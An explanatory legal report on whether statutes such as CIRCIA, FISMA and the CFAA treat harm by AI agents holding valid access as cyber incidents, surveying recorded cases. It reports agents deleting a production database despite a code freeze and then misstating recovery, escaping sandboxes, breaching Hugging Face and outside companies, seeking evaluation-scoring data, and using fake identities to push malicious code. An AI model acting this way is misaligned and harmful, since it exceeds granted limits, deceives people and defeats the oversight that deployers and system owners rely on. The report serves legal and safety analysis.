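# Whether legal definitions of a cyber incident cover an AI acting within its granted permissions

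## What an incident definition asks, and four events that test it

In cybersecurity law, a cyber incident is an event on a computer system that triggers legal duties and government powers. The affected organization may have to report it, and a public agency may gain the right to demand information or help contain the damage. Computer-crime statutes cover many of the same events by making it an offence to break into or damage a system. Legislators wrote much of this law with an intruder in mind. For example, Congress designed the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to prevent hacking, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Because an intruder has no permission to use the system, the absence of permission became a convenient way to tell an incident from ordinary use.

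AI agents make authority less useful for defining an incident. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers through tools, accounts or credentials that people give it. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law-firm advisory of July 2026, observed that organizations now give agents the kind of access that only humans used to control. An agent with a valid administrator account can destroy the same files as a thief with a stolen one. Whether the law treats the two events alike depends on how the definition uses authority, and the wording varies a good deal between statutes.

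There is no settled AI-specific definition to use instead. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments lack a common framework for events in which human oversight fails to constrain an advanced AI, and that there is no clear threshold for when such an event should trigger an emergency response. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that three US agencies published a definition of "control incidents" in October 2026, but in voluntary guidance aimed mainly at the training and testing of advanced agents. An official who wants to act on an AI agent's misconduct today will probably start with cyber law.

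Any such event involves up to three parties. The developer built the AI, the deployer put it into use, and the system owner owns the computer it acts on. One organization may fill all three roles.

### The parts of a definition

Most incident definitions have five elements. The first is an occurrence, which means that something happened or nearly did. The authority element requires the act to be unauthorized, "without lawful authority" or "without right". The harm element requires an effect on data, systems or services. A threshold sets how bad the effect must be before anyone has to report it. In a reporting law, the fifth element is the list of covered entities, the organizations that have the duty to report. An event at any other organization creates no duty under that law, even if it meets the rest of the definition.

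The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which covers US federal agencies' systems, puts three of these pieces in one clause. Under the text published by GovInfo, an incident includes an occurrence that jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. Criminal statutes and the lawsuits they permit usually also require a state of mind. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff bringing a civil claim under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

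It also matters what the authority element applies to. In that CFAA claim, it applies to the access, so the dispute is about whether the defendant was authorized to enter the system or a given part of it. In the FISMA clause, it applies to the harm, so even if an agent's login is valid, one still has to ask whether anybody had lawful authority to put the data in jeopardy. Valid credentials therefore help much more in settling whether the access was authorized than whether the harm was.

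Some laws drop or weaken the authority element. NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, defines incidents by their effect. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* quotes British and EU data-protection law, which covers "accidental or unlawful" destruction of personal data that follows from a breach of security.

The harm element generally rests on three properties of data and systems, and FISMA's definitions of them are a convenient guide:

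- Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on who may see or disclose information. A hospital loses it when a patient's test results reach her employer.
- Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. A changed blood type in a patient's record is a loss of integrity.
- Availability means timely and reliable access to information. It fails when a ward cannot open its records during a night shift.

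FISMA treats destruction as a harm to integrity, so losing a backup harms integrity as well as threatening availability. More importantly, two of the three properties depend on authorization, since confidentiality refers to "authorized restrictions" and integrity depends on what counts as "improper". Even if a definition has no authority element, its harm element can therefore still raise the question of authorization, at least where the harm is a leak or an alteration. Availability doesn't raise that question, because it depends on whether the ward can open its records.

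### Three meanings of "authorized"

A statute may say "authorized" without saying in what respect, and for an AI agent the possible meanings come apart quickly.

In the narrowest, technical sense, an agent's granted permissions are whatever its credentials and settings allow it to do. Whether it can delete backups, for example, depends on whether it uses an administrator account or a billing account, not on what anyone would prefer.

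Authorization can also mean what instructions and policies allow. A deployer may tell an agent in writing to leave certain files alone without blocking its access to them. Eurasia Review gives the examples of a research agent that may inspect a project's code but not contact its maintainer, and a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. In both cases, the agent's account can do more than its assignment allows.

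Or the word can refer to the purpose for which someone granted access. Suppose a hospital lets an agent read every patient record to prepare bills, and writes no rule about any other use. If the agent uses the records to compile a list of local politicians and their illnesses, it meets no technical barrier and breaks no written instruction, but the hospital didn't grant access for that purpose.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, draw a related distinction to control risk. They separate an AI system's deployment context (its intended use and the place where it works), its affordances (the resources it can reach) and its permissions (the authorizations to use those resources). An AI might have the technical means to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish there. They advise limiting permissions to the minimum the task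 requires, which security engineers call least privilege. If deployers did this perfectly, the three meanings would nearly coincide, because an agent could do only what its task called for. In practice, deployers often grant more than that. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that organizations deploy agents with broad and often persistent permissions. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to broaden them further.

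The choice of meaning has decided real disputes about people. The CFAA also punishes those who "exceed authorized access". *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that this phrase applies to insiders, meaning users who already have some access. For years many courts read it to cover anyone who used lawful access to do something the computer's owner had forbidden. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* describes how this reading could turn a breach of a website's terms of service into a computer-crime claim. The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in 2021, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes. Conduct that some courts had treated as unauthorized because a written rule prohibited it could now fall outside the statute.

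### Whose permission counts

All three meanings assume that permission comes from the system's owner. A hospital can authorize an agent to work on the hospital's servers, but a developer cannot authorize its agent to enter a bank's servers, whatever the agent's settings allow. A setting that lets an agent open internet connections covers only the developer's side of the connection, because someone else owns the computer on the other side.

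OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited and revocable access to an account. *Delegation Rights* points out that such tools can make delegation very precise but do not settle whether a user's program should have access when the platform objects.

American courts faced that question when Amazon objected to an agent from Perplexity, an AI company, that browses and buys on Amazon from inside customers' own accounts. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held that users' consent was "not sufficient to grant continuing authorization" once the system owner had expressly revoked permission (quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a district judge relied on that case to bar the agent in March 2026. The Ninth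 Circuit vacated the order in August because, according to Cooley, the customer, and not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Because the ruling depended on who did the accessing, it only weakly supports the idea that a customer's consent can replace the owner's. The support is weaker still where an agent enters a system on which its user has no account.

### The four test events

The following four hypothetical events are used to test every law examined below. None of them involves an outside attacker. Nobody stole the agent's credentials or planted hostile instructions in a document for the agent to read. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and existing law can treat it as an ordinary attack by the person who planted them.

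**The mistaken deletion.** A hospital gives an AI agent administrator rights and asks it to free up storage space. The agent mistakes a set of backups for redundant copies and deletes them. It was doing its assigned task, its credentials allowed the deletion, and no instruction prohibited it. The live records still work, so the wards notice nothing that day, but the hospital has lost its means of recovery. That loss may meet a law's threshold only if the threshold counts exposure to future harm as well as disruption that has already begun.

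**The forbidden copy.** The same agent is under written instructions to keep patient data on the hospital's own systems. It copies patient records to an outside storage service that its credentials can reach. The copy is authorized in the technical sense but not under the instructions, so this event is the best test of which meaning of "authorization" a statute uses.

**Misuse inside the developer.** An AI company gives an agent access to its research systems to help with experiments. The agent uses that access to tamper with the company's records, such as safety test results, or to copy model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The company is the developer, deployer and system owner. No customer has lost a service and no outsider's data has leaked, so a law focused on essential services may not cover the event, even if the tampering was clearly unauthorized. The company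 may not be a covered entity at all.

In the **third-party entry**, an agent has a permitted internet connection, which its developer opened so that it could download software. The agent uses it to find a flaw in another organization's system and get in. It has no authority to enter, since that system's owner never agreed to anything. OpenAI's models did something close to this to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Mondaq's analysis of the case found that most duties on victims, above all breach notification, apply exactly as they did before. It found less clarity about how computer-misuse offences apply and who is responsible for the agent's acts.

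| Test event | Granted permissions | Instructions | Purpose of the access | Property harmed | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Allow it | Do not forbid it | Arguably within it | Integrity, availability | The hospital |
| Forbidden copy | Allow it | Forbid it | Outside it | Confidentiality | The hospital |
| Misuse inside the developer | Allow it | May not address it | Outside it | Integrity or confidentiality | The developer |
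| Third-party entry | Allow the connection only | May not address it | Outside it | Depends on what the agent does once inside | Another organization |

### How far the insider comparison goes

Security professionals have long dealt with harm by people who hold valid access, which they call insider misuse. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the threat as an insider using authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Its list of harms includes the unintentional loss of resources as well as espionage and sabotage. Valid access is therefore part of how CISA defines the threat, and it does not excuse the harm.

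Each of the four test events has a fairly close human counterpart. An administrator runs a cleanup command on the wrong folder. A nurse sends patient files to a personal account, against policy. A researcher alters the results of an experiment. An employee breaks into a competitor's network from the office, so he is an insider at his own company but an ordinary intruder at the competitor.

Yet CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* defines an insider as "any person" with present or past authorized access or knowledge, which means a human being. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and the new material on AI covers AI that people use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-software company SailPoint, argued in SecureWorld's article that insiders now include AI agents. Treating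 agents as insiders is sensible in a security program, but it doesn't make them insiders in law.

An AI agent is hard to compare with an employee on intent and legal duty. If one employee copies a file to sell it and another copies it because she misread the policy, a criminal court will try to tell them apart. Judge John Hinderaker asked while hearing the Perplexity appeal, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" He also said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. As for legal duty, an employee, unlike an AI agent, has signed a contract. She also owes her employer a duty of confidence and can lose her job or her liberty. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", as quoted by Ballard Spahr (2026). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 similarly directs enforcement at the person who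 deployed the agent, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) interprets it.

Holding a human responsible for an agent's act settles who has the duty but makes intent harder to establish. In the forbidden copy, the agent did the opposite of what the hospital's staff wanted and had said in writing. The law recognizes only human intent, and no human chose the act. Recklessness may resolve part of this problem. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company that deliberately disables an AI's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks could face liability under a part of the CFAA that contains a recklessness standard. But that standard applies only to the damage. The provision still requires that someone intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, so it remains unclear whose intent counts. A careful hospital would not be reckless in any case. Cooley notes that the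 Ninth Circuit panel left room for a different result with more autonomous agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may have no clear-cut answer.

All this matters more to a prosecutor than to a hospital deciding whether to file a report. A reporting law whose definition of an incident begins with "an occurrence" can apply without anyone establishing what the agent intended, or whether it can intend anything. The hospital must still work out whether the occurrence was unauthorized, and in which of the word's three meanings.

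## Recorded incidents in which AI agents misused access

Most of the four test events now have real counterparts. AI companies, a customer and a government institute have published accounts of them, nearly all since July 2026. These incidents differ mainly in who owned the affected system and what access, if any, the agent had been given.

### Harm inside the deployer's own systems

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held live data. The customer, Jason Lemkin, announced the loss on July 18 in an X post that LatestLY reprinted. The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. It also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

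Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later and wrote that it "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began separating customers' development and production databases automatically, and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without touching live code. These changes suggest that the agent's granted permissions already covered the live data, so it could delete the data without any break-in, and that only its instructions prohibited this. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway.

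Lemkin's case resembles two of the test events. It caused harm like that of the mistaken deletion, and the agent ignored an instruction, as in the forbidden copy. The agent's technical permissions apparently allowed the deletion, but the customer's instructions prohibited it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an incident during testing of an internal model that can work unattended for very long periods. The model found a better method on a public benchmark for training a small language model in few steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the benchmark's rules, which ask participants to submit results on GitHub, the site where developers share code.

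OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The harm was modest because the leak exposed a training trick rather than patient records, but it was permanent because others had already learned the trick.

In this case, the agent acted only partly within its granted permissions. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that OpenAI had set up to block external access, so it exceeded its technical permissions as well as its instructions. The benchmark's organizers, who were on the receiving end, had invited submissions. Only OpenAI had withheld permission, whereas in an ordinary break-in the owner of the target system withholds it.

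Some smaller incidents in the same publication fit this report's question better. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new monitoring and then replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards missed a few unwanted actions, all of which OpenAI judged low severity. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it did anything. Had it worked, it would have harmed availability entirely within the agent's granted permissions, and nobody outside OpenAI would have had any reason to notice. In another, the model logged in to other machines in its user's workspace without a good reason, and tried and failed to reach other employees' machines.

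A much larger misuse of OpenAI's research systems also began with valid credentials. In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI (2026) said it had given agents a shared login to an internal server so they could install software packages. In May, agents began using that login to leave notes for one another on the server, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training runs involved. They set up this message board "without exploiting a vulnerability". Because OpenAI had not issued the login for this purpose, whether the agents had authority depends on whether the purpose of access matters under a given statute.

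The agents soon went beyond what the login allowed. By May 26 some had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and on June 26 others obtained administrator rights over it. Heavy traffic from the agents took the server down late on July 4. The outage was a clear loss of availability, but it should not be attributed to valid credentials alone, because the agents had already broken through technical limits. Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company reported no effect on customer data or the working of its products.

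An internal OpenAI team had already observed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. After the outage, however, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. People with direct access to the logs reacted more strongly to a broken server than to a misused login, and other organizations might well do the same when they decide what counts as an incident.

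### Internet access that the tester switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI let the agents download tools and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse, because it wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

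Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

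AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute published its account on August 4, according to RANE (2026). It found no real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. A law that requires completed damage would therefore have little basis to apply, while one that also covers serious attempts or imminent danger might apply.

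The agents' authority differed between AISI's systems and the systems they connected to. On AISI's side, the agents had permission to use the internet, and AISI had not told them to stay off it or to avoid deceiving people. The institute explained that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. No agent broke out of its sandbox. The agents did exceed the scope of their task, but in a number of runs a faulty prompt implied that they could not solve the challenge within that scope. AISI doesn't consider the prompt a full explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

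GitHub and its users had not agreed to any of this. Anyone can open a GitHub account and propose a change to a public project, but the agent used false names and got around some network restrictions there. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity violated its terms of service. These facts would reopen, for an AI agent, the American dispute over whether violating terms of service makes access unauthorized. They would be easier to classify under a law that looks at deception or at the harmful code itself.

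### Entries into other organizations' systems

It was much easier to tell whether access was authorized at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The company had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know which AI model was involved, who was running it or what instructions it had. Hugging Face did not need those facts to establish that the access was unauthorized, because it knew it had not let the intruder in.

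OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own on July 21. It had been testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks agents to find and exploit flaws in assigned software. The agents' only permitted route out of their sandbox was the internal package server. OpenAI had rebuilt that server after the July outage, but agents found a new flaw in it and reached the internet on July 8. They suspected that Hugging Face hosted material about the evaluation, so they then looked for it there.

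On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. The credentials worked, but the agent had not been granted permission to use them, because neither their owners nor Hugging Face had given them to it. Between July 11 and 13, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers. OpenAI later reported that they also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control over one cluster of machines. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset.

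METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

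The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the evaluation would score them, whereas OpenAI's first statement had described a search for test solutions. In neither account did a human ask for an attack on Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). One agent described the activity as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, which OpenAI published, and then continued. These details would matter to a court deciding what anyone intended, but Hugging Face had still given the agents no permission.

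OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own past cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it breaks into a fictional network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live internet connection after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment Anthropic used. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

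The most serious incident involved Opus 4.7. A fictional target company had the same name as a real website domain, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner at a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

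The agents bypassed no technical barrier on Anthropic's side to get online, and it is doubtful that they disobeyed an instruction. They were told that they had no internet access, which was false, but that statement did not prohibit them from using the internet. Anthropic considers the events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That distinction helps explain what went wrong and may affect who is to blame, but it gives the agents no authority over the three organizations' computers.

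### Which events become public

| Event | Owner of the affected system | Access granted | Instruction or task | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | The customer, for the data | Apparently reached the live database | Freeze changes; show them first | Customer, July 18, 2025 |
| OpenAI model's GitHub post, 2026 | OpenAI, for the sandbox | No external access | Post only to Slack | OpenAI, July 20, 2026 |
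| Misuse of OpenAI's package server, May to July 2026 | OpenAI | Shared login for installing software | Various training and test tasks | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| AISI tests, July 2026 | GitHub and its users | Open internet | Solve the challenge; no rule against using the internet | AISI, August 4, 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Package installation only | Exploit the assigned software | Hugging Face, July 16, 2026 |
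| Breaches by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Three outside organizations | Internet, by mistake | Find the flag; no limits on where | Anthropic, July 30, 2026 |

The requirement that an act be unauthorized is easy to meet in the Hugging Face breach and the three breaches that Anthropic found, because the owners never agreed to the access. The Replit deletion and the early notes on OpenAI's server are harder cases because the agents used access that someone had given them. The case for calling those acts unauthorized depends on a freeze, an instruction or the purpose of a login. Most of that evidence is in the deployer's prompts and settings, so a regulator who saw only the affected system's logs might find a valid account being used in a way its permissions allowed.

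The harder cases were also less dramatic. Lemkin got his data back, and OpenAI's stray command timed out. These outcomes don't show that agents rarely do serious damage with access they hold, because such damage may go unreported. A break-in gives a second organization a reason to investigate and speak publicly, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI came forward. When an agent damages its deployer's own records, the deployer may be the only party that knows, and its staff could repair the files and attribute the event to an administrator's error. The Replit case became public because the customer chose to post about it.

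Even a break-in can go unnoticed. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27, and the two it reached had not detected anything. They learned of the break-ins because Anthropic had searched its own transcripts. A hospital that uses an agent to sort its backups is unlikely to keep a comparable record, let alone search it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the main public list of such events, has the same limitation. It contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, with 21 of those from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment supplied the other two anonymously. None of the cases came from an ordinary business that had deployed an agent and reported the result.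 Because METR includes only deliberate acts, the mistaken deletion would not qualify, however much data a hospital lost. METR also cautions that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

The recorded incidents are also biased toward overstating the risk in ordinary use. The breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims came from tests in which developers had reduced the usual safeguards and asked agents to attack something, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent in a billing department would break into another company. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it found, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

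Independent checking has so far concentrated on the events that involved an outside victim. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR stated that any removal important to its conclusions was noted. The investigation excluded the earlier misuse during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the public account of those events relies on OpenAI and the advisers it engaged. METR's staff acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they were aware their work might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators.

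## CIRCIA: harm "without lawful authority"

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require hospitals, banks, power companies and many other organizations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. They will have 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe such an incident has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. The requirement hasn't taken effect yet because Congress left much of the detail to a regulation. CISA proposed one in April 2024, and the final version was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026).

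The core of the definition is already law, however. It covers harm "without lawful authority", a phrase that can be read to either exempt or include an AI agent with valid credentials. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), includes a long commentary on how the agency understands the statute, and several of its examples bear on this question.

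### From an occurrence to a duty to report

The definition is spread over several provisions. Under 6 U.S.C. 650(12), an incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. Section 681(5) narrows this to a "cyber incident" by excluding occurrences that imminently but do not actually jeopardize the system or its information. Section 681b(c)(2) sets the minimum severity for a reportable incident and lists two exclusions. CISA may raise that minimum in its rule but may not lower it.

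Together with the proposed rule, these provisions amount to five questions:

1. Is the organization a covered entity?
2. Did an occurrence actually jeopardize its systems or the information on them?
3. Did this happen without lawful authority?
4. Did it lead to at least one of four impacts?
5. Does an exclusion apply?

The organization must report if the answer is yes to the first four questions and no to the last.

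The second question excludes near misses. CISA gives blocked phishing attempts and failed attempts to gain access as examples of events that organizations typically would not have to report. The same reasoning would probably exclude the command OpenAI's model used to try to stop every process it could on its machine, since the command timed out. It would also exclude the malicious code that an agent in AISI's tests offered to an open-source maintainer, who refused it.

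Jeopardy means danger, so a system can be in actual jeopardy before anything has gone wrong. If an agent opens a hole in a hospital's firewall, the hospital's records are in danger from that moment. But CISA reads the statute to require an actual impact as well, so the hospital would have nothing to report until the hole led to one of these:

- **A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.** CISA would look at the type, volume, impact and duration of the loss. A large data breach would typically count, and a few minutes' outage of a public website typically would not.
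- **A serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operational systems and processes.** CISA's examples include an incident that noticeably raises the chance of a hazardous chemical release.
- **A disruption of the organization's ability to do business or to deliver goods or services.** The statute has no word such as "serious" here, but CISA reads some level of significance into it.
- **Unauthorized access by way of someone else's compromise.** The intrusion must come through a cloud provider, a managed service provider or another company that hosts data, or through a supply chain compromise, such as a tampered software update. CISA sets no minimum severity for this impact, because one such compromise can reach a great many organizations at once.

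CISA declined to limit these impacts to critical systems or particular methods of attack. Some commenters had also asked it to cover only incidents that result from malicious intent, but the proposed definition contains no such limit.

### Two readings of the authority element

The proposed rule doesn't define "lawful authority". There are two main ways to read it.

On the access reading, authority to use a system covers whatever the user does there. An AI agent with valid credentials therefore has lawful authority, and its acts cannot amount to a cyber incident, however much damage they do. On the harm reading, an act has lawful authority only if someone authorized the jeopardy itself. Suppose a bank gives an administrator full rights over its payroll database, and he wipes it on his last day. The access reading treats this as a personnel problem, but the harm reading treats it as a cyber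 incident because the bank gave him the power to delete the database without authorizing its loss.

The grammar supports the harm reading. As in FISMA, "without lawful authority" modifies "jeopardizes", and the definition doesn't mention access. Congress did refer to "unauthorized access" elsewhere, in the part of section 681b(c)(2) on which the fourth impact is based. In *United States v. Thomas*, a case about an administrator who sabotaged his employer's systems, a federal appeals court similarly read the CFAA's phrase about damage "without authorization".

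Supporters of the access reading can reasonably reply that permission to do something usually includes permission for its ordinary effects. A hospital that lets an administrator delete files has accepted that files will disappear, and it would be strange to require a second permission for the "jeopardy". Owners almost never explicitly permit jeopardy or approve accidents in advance, so the harm reading, taken literally, makes almost every serious computer mistake unauthorized. It could extend a law about cyberattacks to IT failures in general. Much of CISA's commentary does concern adversaries, whose methods the agency wants to learn so that it can warn other potential victims.

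CISA proposes to exclude lawfully authorized government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and says this exclusion further clarifies what "without lawful authority" means. In that example, the authority comes from a court. An owner's consent must be another source, because otherwise every owner who erased an old laptop would cause an incident. A software setting is harder to treat as a source of authority. It may be good evidence of what an owner agreed to, but it is very weak evidence if someone chose it by mistake.

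### What CISA's examples imply

The best support for the harm reading is CISA's example of a contractor who, while working within the terms of a contract, accidentally misconfigures one of the client's devices and causes a service outage. CISA says "a cyber incident could occur" in this situation even though the contractor acted in good faith at the owner's request. It then uses an exclusion to exempt the event from the reporting duty.

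The contractor had permission to use the device and change its settings. If that permission had counted as lawful authority, there would have been no cyber incident for CISA to exclude. The example therefore suggests that someone with properly granted access can cause a cyber incident, even by accident.

The mere existence of the exclusion doesn't show as much. Lawmakers sometimes exclude things that a definition already leaves out, just to be safe, and CISA's exclusion for government activity looks like an example. The good-faith exclusion would also have some use even if authority depends on access. CISA describes a cloud provider that authorizes a penetration test, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the test accidentally takes down a service used by customers who never agreed to the test. The misconfiguration example is stronger evidence because the client owned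 the device and had invited the contractor to work on it.

CISA also gives an example in which a gap in an organization's access controls gives an "unauthorized employee" administrative access. CISA explains that this would not count under the fourth impact, which requires a compromise of a third party or the supply chain, but could count under one of the other three. CISA calls the employee unauthorized even though the system accepted them as an administrator, so an agent's technical permissions do not settle whether it had authority. The example is less useful for an agent whose deployer made it an administrator on purpose.

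An example about data theft comes closer to that case. CISA's list of incidents that would probably be reportable includes intentional exfiltration of sensitive data "in an unauthorized manner for an unauthorized purpose", such as unauthorized downloading to a flash drive or an online storage account. A person who copies files to a flash drive is often an insider who was allowed to open them. By referring to purpose, CISA implies that an insider's authority depends on why the organization gave her access. But the example describes intentional copying that is unauthorized in both manner and purpose, so it gives less support for calling an accidental leak unauthorized, or a transfer by an approved method for a bad reason.

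The neighboring definition of a "cybersecurity threat," in Section 650(8), covers actions that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system's security but excludes those that only violate a consumer's terms of service or license. Congress would hardly have needed that exception if breaking a written rule could never make an act unauthorized. The definition of an incident has no such exception. This is consistent with the harm reading, but it is weak evidence because "unauthorized" and "without lawful authority" are different phrases.

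The harm reading is better overall, provided it has some limits. CISA refers to "activity without lawful authority", which suggests that someone or something has to act. A disk that wears out would not be a cyber incident, even though nobody authorized it to fail. It also makes sense to treat an owner as having authorized the expected effects of its requests. A hospital that tells an agent to erase a retired server has authorized the loss of the data on it. Effects that the hospital forbade, or plainly would not have accepted, fall outside that authority.

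This conclusion depends heavily on commentary on a proposed rule. CISA could drop the misconfiguration example from the final version, and a court could read the statute differently.

### "Regardless of cause"

For the first three impacts, a substantial cyber incident under the proposed rule would include any cyber incident "regardless of cause". An AI agent's mistake is a cause, so it seems at first that the hospital must report it whether or not the agent had authority.

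The phrase "regardless of cause" does not remove the authority element, because it applies to a "cyber incident", and an event is a cyber incident only if it meets the full definition, including that element. The phrase stops an organization from avoiding a report because of how the incident came about. CISA wanted to prevent a "blind spot" in which an organization suffers serious harm but doesn't report it because the trouble began with a supplier's product. It also wanted to cover attacks on both known and new flaws. Elsewhere in the commentary, CISA states that an organization that is certain of the cause has to report only if the incident happened without lawful authority. That condition would not apply if "regardless of cause" had removed the authority element.

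Under the phrase "without lawful authority," a hospital still could not argue that an event falls outside the rule simply because an AI agent chose the harmful action and no hacker was involved.

### The good-faith exclusion

Congress excluded any cyber incident "perpetrated in good faith by an entity in response to a specific request" from the owner or operator of the information system. CISA copied this exclusion into its proposal. On the harm reading, the exclusion is the main thing that separates an honest mistake from something worth reporting, so it matters whether it can apply to an AI agent.

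The agent itself is probably not an "entity". When CISA explains which organizations the rule covers, it interprets the word to mean a person or organization with legal standing, and it lists software among the things that would not qualify. CISA was not discussing the exclusion there, but a word normally has the same meaning throughout a statute.

One could conclude that the exclusion never covers an AI agent's mistakes. A hospital would then have to report a mistaken deletion by its agent, but not the same mistake by a human contractor. It is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that, except perhaps because CISA might learn more from unfamiliar kinds of failure.

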